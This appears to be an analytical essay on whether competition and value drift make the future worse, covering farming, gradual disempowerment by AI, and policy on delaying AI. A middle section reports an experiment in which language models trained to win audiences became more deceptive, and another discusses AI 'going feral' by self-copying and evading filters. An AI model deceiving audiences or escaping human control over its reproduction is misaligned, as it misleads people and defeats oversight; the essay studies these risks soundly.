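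Skeletons suggest that the change to farming was bad for health. According to the 2021 review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, researchers in the 1980s found that adults generally became shorter after the change and that their bones showed more signs of disease. Later studies have largely confirmed this, although in a few places height stayed the same or rose slightly. Early farmers faced more famine and ate a narrower range of nutrients, and their settled villages exposed them to more infections. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (2016), Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock measured 407 adult skeletons from central and southeastern Europe. They report impaired growth after farming arrived, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

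*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023), a study of the central Mediterranean, found that early farmers were smaller but that their numbers grew because women had children at shorter intervals. Disease may have diverted energy from growth to the immune system. The evidence also fits a trade-off in which bodies used less energy for growth and more for reproduction. If so, farming made people both less healthy and more numerous, as Assadi's account would predict.

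Farming may also have reduced leisure. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (2024) reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less time to sit and rest. Children in farming societies also generally start work earlier, according to the same review. But weaker bones may still have been strong enough for daily life, according to the review, and the Agta are an imperfect guide to people who lived thousands of years ago.

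The evidence about health is stronger than the evidence about choice. Foragers left no record of what they wanted, and some families may have welcomed a settled life with more children even if their descendants were worse off. The skeletons also give no sign that people stopped wanting rest or good food. Early farmers seem closer to Alexander's fish farmers, who still want clean water but can't get it, than to his rats, whose descendants no longer want to make art.

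### Technology, drifting values and industrial wealth

Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, thinks technological and economic change has transformed societies much more than random drift in values has. People became less egalitarian and more willing to own slaves largely as a result of taking up farming, and these changes in attitude were not why they took it up. Garfinkel estimates that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it actually did.

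This is an intuitive judgement, and there are counterexamples. Vegetarianism has long been much more common in India than in southern China, though the two have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agrees that such differences matter and can last for more than a thousand years, but he expects technology to matter more over longer periods. He adds that random drift could become relatively more important if selection weakened, as Hanson believes it has.

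Garfinkel's view supports the idea that new technology will change which ways of life succeed, but he doubts that human values would drift without limit if technology stood still.

Industrialisation is the main historical evidence against pessimism. Factories also spread through competition, between firms and between states, and nobody planned the overall result. Yet average income is now far above subsistence, and most parents can expect all their children to reach adulthood. Assadi points out that rich societies can also sustain practices that put them at a disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make their economies more competitive.

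He suspects that this freedom is temporary, because it depends on technology changing so fast that each stage ends before the practices best suited to it can displace the others.

Competition therefore seems to have made life worse for many generations of early farmers and better for most people in industrial societies. One possible reason for the difference is that industrial firms and states needed healthy, educated workers and had to pay them. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so workers' income has grown along with the economy.

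### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence on people. People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they can't function without them, and this may protect people more than voting does. If AI replaces human labour and judgement, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and strikes and consumer choices lose much of their force. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

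**The economy** supplies what people want because they have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. A firm that keeps humans in charge of hiring or investment may lose to one that hands those decisions to faster, cheaper AI. Labour laws and payroll taxes raise the cost of human workers but not of machines. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect machines to take over, which makes the replacement more likely. Once workers no longer receive most of the income, production shifts toward what others will pay for. Humans might grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. In a worse case, machines would outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

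States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can keep power by sharing the money with elites and the military. Taxes on AI companies could put other governments in the same position. Human police and soldiers can also refuse an order or let a hated government fall, but rulers with automated forces would have less to fear from a revolt.

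Culture depends on people to pass it on. A belief that badly harmed the communities that held it tended to disappear when those communities failed, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems produce and spread much of what people read, a belief could survive without human communities to support it. Kulveit and colleagues give a minor example of an idea suited to spreading through AI systems. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered later models' training data. Some models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

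Using one of these systems to correct another could create a new problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would rely on the state for their living just as the state stopped relying on them for revenue.

### Ownership, resistance and the job market

One objection is that humans will own the AI systems and collect the profits. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, responded in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power also became figureheads.

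Duvenaud expects humans to live well, perhaps for a long time. The danger comes when the machine economy runs short of land or energy, and an acre that supports a few people could instead run millions of virtual minds that many regard as more deserving. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. The aristocrats are better evidence that humans would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihood, since by his account the aristocrats became only a little poorer.

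Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that people would let the process go so far. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to a scenario in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks the scenario treats technology as too independent of the people who use it. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise set off large political conflicts before the technology arrived. Jedlička argues that these conflicts could slow, divert or reverse the trend, though he does not promise that they would end well.

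Duvenaud had already said that he expects opposition to fail because politicians would promise to protect jobs, but competition would leave them no workable way to slow automation. He also argued that a government facing millions of unemployed people with time to protest might restrict protest to survive. His argument is more convincing about the later stages of automation than the early ones. Strikes and votes still work while employers and governments need people, so a movement that started early would have power that a later one might lack.

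So far, AI has replaced only a small part of human work. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) concluded in August that AI was changing work faster than employment, with no sign of mass unemployment in broad measures. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, taken about a year apart. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In the second, from 2026, 14% said that it had, while two-thirds reported little or no change in total employment because of AI. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that AI seemed to be affecting the job market, though less than one might expect.

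OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), an analysis of 921 occupations, also finds no simple pattern of displacement. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but its explanation is plausible. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, and lower prices can increase demand for a service enough to keep its workers employed.

These figures are only weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' view. In a model they present, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before machines can do every task. So both they and many of their critics would expect a healthy job market at this stage. They also suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make.

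### Language models that compete for an audience

An experiment offers more direct evidence about honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win customers, votes and attention, and tested whether the training made them more deceptive. They used two small models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles.

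In each contest, a simulated audience compared two messages about the same product, candidate or event. The audience consisted of twenty copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each given a different personal description. Each copy wrote some thoughts and picked a favourite. One training method trained the competing model to write messages like those most of the audience preferred. The other, which usually worked better, also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then compared messages with their source material and flagged problems.

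The table gives results for the method that used the audience's thoughts. A model that had not improved would win 50% of contests against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Problem | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
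| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. The rate of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled. The mistakes could be subtle. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source gave a toll of at least 78.

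The rates remained low, however, and deception did not always increase with success. Llama's social media posts won more contests while containing less disinformation. Qwen produced about four more misleading sales pitches in a test set of 1,024, but its pitches became hardly more popular. The paper's abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although those figures come from different training methods.

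The simulated audience is a serious limitation because it loses no money on a bad purchase, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people might use outside knowledge to punish false claims. The results also changed when they described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography. Populism and misrepresentation in sales still rose, but election disinformation stayed level on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. Real people judged only Llama's sales pitches. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive but doesn't show that deception was the reason.

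The experiment supports a modest version of Alexander's argument. Pressure to please an audience can erode honesty when the audience can't easily check what it hears, which is also when markets and elections restrain competition least. El and Zou encountered one safeguard when OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train an OpenAI model on election material. They found no similar block on training for sales or social media.

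### Whether AI is under domestication

Researchers decided what to reward in El and Zou's models, which did not multiply by themselves. Companies likewise decide which models to train, release and withdraw. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say they think this control matters more than the fact of selection. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions and so favour selfish, power-seeking systems.

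Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of dogs. In the wild, selfish animals usually leave more young, but not when a breeder favours obedience. Biologists generally call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated. Companies have good commercial reasons to weed out systems that deceive or threaten their users. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed systems to be as lethal as possible.

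If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, their domestication would end. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". If the copies also varied, those best at surviving and spreading would multiply, regardless of what anyone wanted. The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous, but add that selection might still not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own development.

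The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the danger is closer. Müller, quoted by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, warns that "evolving AI systems will be particularly hard to control". The three point out that anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights. A company may select for docility, but later users may select for virality or the ability to evade filters. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which had little effect on how easy the animals were to control, but AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other species.

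Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and their different tastes produced many kinds of dog. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The dog example is a good answer to the point about public weights, but the chess comparison is weak because chess programs can only choose moves in a game. Boudry accepts that some AI will probably go feral eventually, through an accident or malice. Attempts to eradicate it would favour the versions hardest to eradicate. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of humanity.

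The comparison with domestication answers Hendrycks better than it answers Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument does not assume that AI systems are selfish. An employer who selects AI for obedience and low cost is still selecting a replacement for human workers. People could also gradually lose control over how AI systems reproduce without any system escaping, if companies let AI systems decide which models to train, buy and copy.

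Uploads might not start out domesticated. In Bostrom's drudgery scenario, they earn money and buy hardware to run copies of themselves, so they control their reproduction from the beginning. If employers owned the uploads and chose which ones to copy, the uploads would count as domesticated, but competition might leave the employers little freedom to select for anything except output.

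## What accepting the conclusion does to the case for AI risk

Hanson and people who accept the conclusion he rejects can agree that if unpredictable change will make AI values worthless, it will do the same to the values of human descendants. Hanson finds it absurd that descendants' values will become worthless, so he infers that the argument about AI has gone wrong somewhere. Someone who trusts that argument can infer instead that descendants' values are in danger too. Both inferences are valid. An argument's consequences refute it only if they are false, so the comparison with descendants doesn't refute the argument about AI for someone who already thinks human value change could be catastrophic.

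The conditional limits what anyone can consistently believe. A reader might start out 60% sure of the argument about AI and 90% sure that human value change is safe. If they accept the parity, being 60% sure of the AI argument means they can be at most 40% sure that human change is safe. They have to lower one of the two figures, and which one depends on the evidence behind each.

Hanson's version of the conclusion is also stronger than his opponents need. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* he divides future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them", and concludes that we must prevent any changed group from outgrowing us. This covers every change that selection or training causes, and a historical example counts against it. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000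 BC, so he finds plenty of worth in values four thousand years away from his own.

A more modest conclusion is that value change becomes catastrophic if it goes undirected for long enough, particularly once people can copy and edit minds. But if human values can survive forty centuries of mostly undirected change, then change through training doesn't automatically destroy all value either. The case for AI risk therefore needs a further reason, such as AI's different starting point or its speed. Accepting the conclusion about humans removes an objection to that case but doesn't support it.

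### By whose standard a future is bad

Anyone who calls a distant future catastrophic is judging it by a standard that its inhabitants may not share. Some people avoid the problem by saying that whatever wins the competition is better. Bostrom answers with the example of a plague that kills all mammals. The plague would have proved fitter, but few people would say the world had improved. The example shows that fitness is not the same as worth, but it doesn't establish which standard is right.

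Assadi defines an evolutionary future by the wishes of whoever was dominant before the competition began. A compromise that leaves all the dominant actors partly dissatisfied still counts as chosen if they could have agreed to it in a bargain. We can use this definition to judge whether anyone chose a future, but not whether that future is good. For most of history the dominant actors were kings and landowners, and the future they would have chosen might have suited few of their subjects.

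People could instead judge the future by their present values, but past generations could have condemned us in the same way. An Egyptian priest who foresaw a world without offerings to his gods might have called it a catastrophe and tried to prevent it. Hanson says that our ancestors took a risk by allowing us to exist, and asks why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what to become, as we do.

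Judging by what people would want on reflection might reduce the conflict. Mowshowitz argues that much ancient worship was a kind of transaction, so someone who learned that Apollo gave nothing in return would be content to stop. Hanson replies that most people did not see their attitudes to marriage, war and death as practical calculations. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that surface values change while deeper ones, such as the wish to be happy, stay much the same, but Hanson says the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. These are broad impressions of history, and we can't check them by asking the ancients.

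Hanson also doubts that people know their own deepest values. They may not know whether they want profit in order to be liked, or want to be liked in order to make a profit. If they don't, they can't say that an AI wants profit for the wrong reasons. Grace replies that she can still judge an extreme case. A world where nothing happens except a number growing in a ledger would lack whatever she cares about, even if she can't say exactly what that is.

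Grace's reply suggests a limit to the objection from past generations. The priest could have been wrong about us because our world is full of people whose lives he had not understood. Someone today who is horrified by their descendants' families or religion might be making the same mistake. But a world without conscious beings would contain nobody whose life they could misjudge. So although the objection is a good reason to be modest about most changes in values, it is a poor reason to accept the loss of all experience.

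### A danger that is no longer special to AI

Accepting the conclusion makes AI one case of the wider problem of value drift. Matthew Barnett explains what this could mean for policy in the comments on *Saying the quiet part out loud*, a forum post about how much AI risk to accept for the sake of people alive today. He notes that claims that more than 10⁵⁰ future lives are at stake usually assume that values will become fixed and civilisation will then spread through the universe. If values keep drifting, aligning the first generation of smarter-than-human AIs only postpones the arrival of alien values.

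Barnett doesn't know of a good solution to later drift. He mentions a permanent, very strict global regime that would prevent cultural, biological and artificial evolution, but thinks this "might be worse than the disease". He concludes that solving AI alignment may be comparable in value to curing ageing for people who already exist.

This conclusion challenges a common argument for delaying AI, which *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes and criticises. Delay would hold back medicine and shorten the lives of some people alive today, but its supporters consider this harm negligible compared with reducing the risk of losing all future generations. Barnett argues that if value drift will ruin the distant future anyway, the harm is no longer negligible.

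His conclusion, however, requires near-certainty that drift will not be solved. Suppose that a delay lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and that civilisation would then have only a 1% chance of solving drift. With 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, the delay still saves 10⁴⁶ lives on average, compared with the eight billion people alive now. The chance of solving drift would have to be around 1 in 10³⁸ for the average number of lives saved to fall to eight billion. It is reasonable to distrust sums that multiply small chances by enormous numbers, but that is a reason to distrust the standard case even without considering drift.

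Drift matters more when choosing which problem to work on. A good long-term future requires both aligned AI and a solution to later drift, so the two chances multiply. If the chance of alignment were 50% and the chance of solving drift were 10%, the overall chance would be 5%. Raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points would increase the overall chance to 6%, while raising the chance of solving drift by the same amount would increase it to 10%. People who accept the conclusion therefore have a reason to work on drift now, although a failure of alignment could leave nobody to finish the work.

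Another commenter asks how drift could continue if AIs with stable goals held most of the computing power and stepped in whenever human values drifted too far. Barnett replies that variation and selection will keep changing values unless some strong force prevents it. But these AIs might be that force. If they could coordinate well enough to stop selection everywhere, they would amount to a singleton and pose all the dangers of one.

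### Speed, size and irreversibility

AI could still be the more urgent danger even if human value change is equally bad in the end. In the same thread, Ben Pace compares Barnett's point to telling a ten-year-old who is about to be hit by a car that she will be a different person in twenty years anyway. Barnett answers that the person in the comparison should be ninety, because she would then face death within a few years whatever happened.

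Postponing a catastrophe can be worth a lot even if nobody ever prevents it. If drift took 10,000 years to ruin everything, and the population stayed at eight billion with lifespans of eighty years, a trillion people would live in the meantime, more than a hundred times the number alive today.

Pace also objects to treating cultural change and extermination by an alien species as the same kind of event. People whose wants change as they grow richer may still have much in common with their ancestors. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* similarly accepts that children often grow up with values slightly different from their parents', but contrasts them with an AI that cares only about building pyramids.

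Hanson expects AIs to resemble us more than this. He predicts that they will inherit human disputes, such as the one between followers of Plato and Aristotle, and will care about them sincerely. Mowshowitz thinks that past human societies seem acceptable to him because of specific features of human biology. If he is right, biology limits how far human values can move but doesn't limit AIs, which is a reason to worry more about AI now. That difference may disappear later, because genetic engineering or uploading could loosen the limit on humans.

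Irreversible changes are also more urgent to prevent than changes people can correct. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people could solve AI alignment given enough time and effort, but warns that they could lose power permanently if they keep building more AI systems, and more capable ones, without much progress on alignment. Ordinary cultural change usually leaves some people who object and can try to reverse it. Competition among uploads might not, because it could remove the wish to object. By this test, some human futures are as urgent to prevent as a permanent loss of power to AI.

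Speed is the most disputed difference. A commenter under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* agrees with Hanson that value drift is not specific to AI, but thinks AI makes it urgent by speeding up every kind of change. Hanson argues in his 2025 review that clock time shouldn't matter. In his conversation with Mowshowitz, he adds that the economy could double every year without exceeding our ability to adapt. When Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, Hanson says he means the dominant actors in the economy, whoever they are.

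Those actors might not include biological humans. Suppose each generation of minds keeps 99% of what the previous one cared about, and a human parliament reviews the changes every five years. If a generation lasts twenty-five years, 99.8% of the original values remain at the first review. If the minds are uploads and a generation lasts a week, 260 generations pass before the first review, and only about 7% remain. If the reviewers ran as fast as the uploads, they would meet about every day and a half, and 99.8% would again remain at the first review.

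Hanson is therefore right that speed does no harm by itself. It becomes dangerous when the people who might object live much more slowly than the minds that are changing. Reviewers as fast as those minds could solve this only if their own values stayed stable, since they would go through just as many generations.

### Whether the view licenses control over all descendants

If unguided change is so dangerous, people alive today might seem entitled to decide what all their descendants will value, an idea Hanson finds alarming. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing fears about AI to the fear of letting in too many foreigners, or of giving young people too much freedom to question traditions. In the conversation with Grace, he warns that a civilisation afraid of change might coordinate to prevent it, never settle other stars and slowly decay.

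C. S. Lewis described a more extreme version of such control in *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in another essay from his series. Lewis imagined a generation that learns to shape human nature so well that a few people, whom he called "the conditioners", can choose the values of everyone born afterwards. Teachers have always tried to shape their pupils, but Lewis thought good teachers passed on a morality that they also had to obey, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners recognise no such morality, so they treat later people as a poultry-keeper treats chickens, for purposes the chickens know nothing about.

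Carlsmith thinks Lewis's book is wrong about many things, but he takes the comparison seriously. If advanced AI lets people fix the values that guide the future, the present generation could end up in the conditioners' position. A global democratic vote would do little to change this, because the voters would still be very few compared with the people their decision affected. Lewis's complaint would also still apply if the decision were based on what the present generation would want after reflection. But Carlsmith points out that nobody can leave an AI's values to nature, since whoever builds the AI will shape them, carefully or by accident.

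Much of this worry applies to forbidding change, but people can keep the ability to correct changes without forbidding them. Suppose some uploads want to remove their capacity for boredom. A government that feared the result could ban the edit forever. Or it could prevent only irreversible changes, by letting 1% of uploads make the edit, requiring them to store their original versions, and allowing everyone to decide ten years later whether the edit should spread.

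Hanson's best argument against caution is that people often have to do things in order to learn about them. He asks Grace to imagine people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like, or waiting twenty years to think before they built any, and says they probably wouldn't have come up with much. A trial with 1% of uploads also answers this argument, because it would let people learn by doing.

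One commenter under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* would be more cautious and wait until people could reliably judge which directions of change were desirable. The commenter thinks this is worth waiting more than ten years out of a billion, but accepts that people might never make enough progress and could hold back the future permanently. A time limit would reduce that risk if people kept to it.

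A rule protecting the ability to correct mistakes would still restrict descendants, who could not give up that ability even if they wanted to, but it would restrict people alive today in the same way. Some constitutions similarly stop a majority from abolishing elections, which limits current voters to protect later ones. People who adopt such a rule claim much less authority than the conditioners do.

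However, the rule would be as hard to enforce as the bans Bostrom rejects, because one hidden copy could multiply. The inspectors needed to prevent this could become the permanent regime Barnett fears. Assadi warns more generally that attempts to stop value erosion might increase other risks.

### What each combination implies about AI

People who fear both AI and the unchecked evolution of human values have reasons to delay AI and reasons to build it. Delay gives researchers more time to align AI, but an aligned AI might be the only way to restrain competition. Suppose an AI built today had a 50% chance of protecting what people value, and an AI built after fifty more years of research had an 80% chance. Waiting would be better if the chance of competition doing irreversible damage during those fifty years was below 37.5%. At 37.5%, waiting would give the same 50% chance as building now,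 because there would be a 62.5% chance of avoiding the damage and then an 80% chance that the AI worked.

Accepting the parity argument's conclusion leaves the case for temporarily delaying AI largely intact, provided the delay also covers uploads and applies in every country. Human values change slowly enough that fifty years of ordinary history would probably do less damage than misaligned AI. Fifty years of competition among uploads could do far more damage than ordinary history, and countries that waited might lose control to those that didn't. The case for a permanent delay becomes weaker, because the danger from changes in human values would remain.

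People who fear only changes in human values have a reason to build AI soon, but they may want opposite things from it. Someone who shares Bostrom's fear of strong selection would want AI to restrain competition. Hanson, who thinks selection among human cultures is too weak, hopes in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* that competition among AIs will restore strong selection. The table covers only the danger from changes in values, so people in any row might still want to delay AI for other reasons, such as its use in weapons.

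| Human value change | AI value change | Delay AI? | Build AI to stop competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Yes, while research improves the odds faster than competition does damage | Only once people can align it reliably |
| Catastrophic | Not catastrophic | No, because human values would keep drifting in the meantime | Yes, if strong selection is the danger; Hanson would use AI to increase competition instead |
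| Not catastrophic | Catastrophic | Yes, as in the standard case for delay | No, because human competition poses no comparable danger |
| Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic | No | No |
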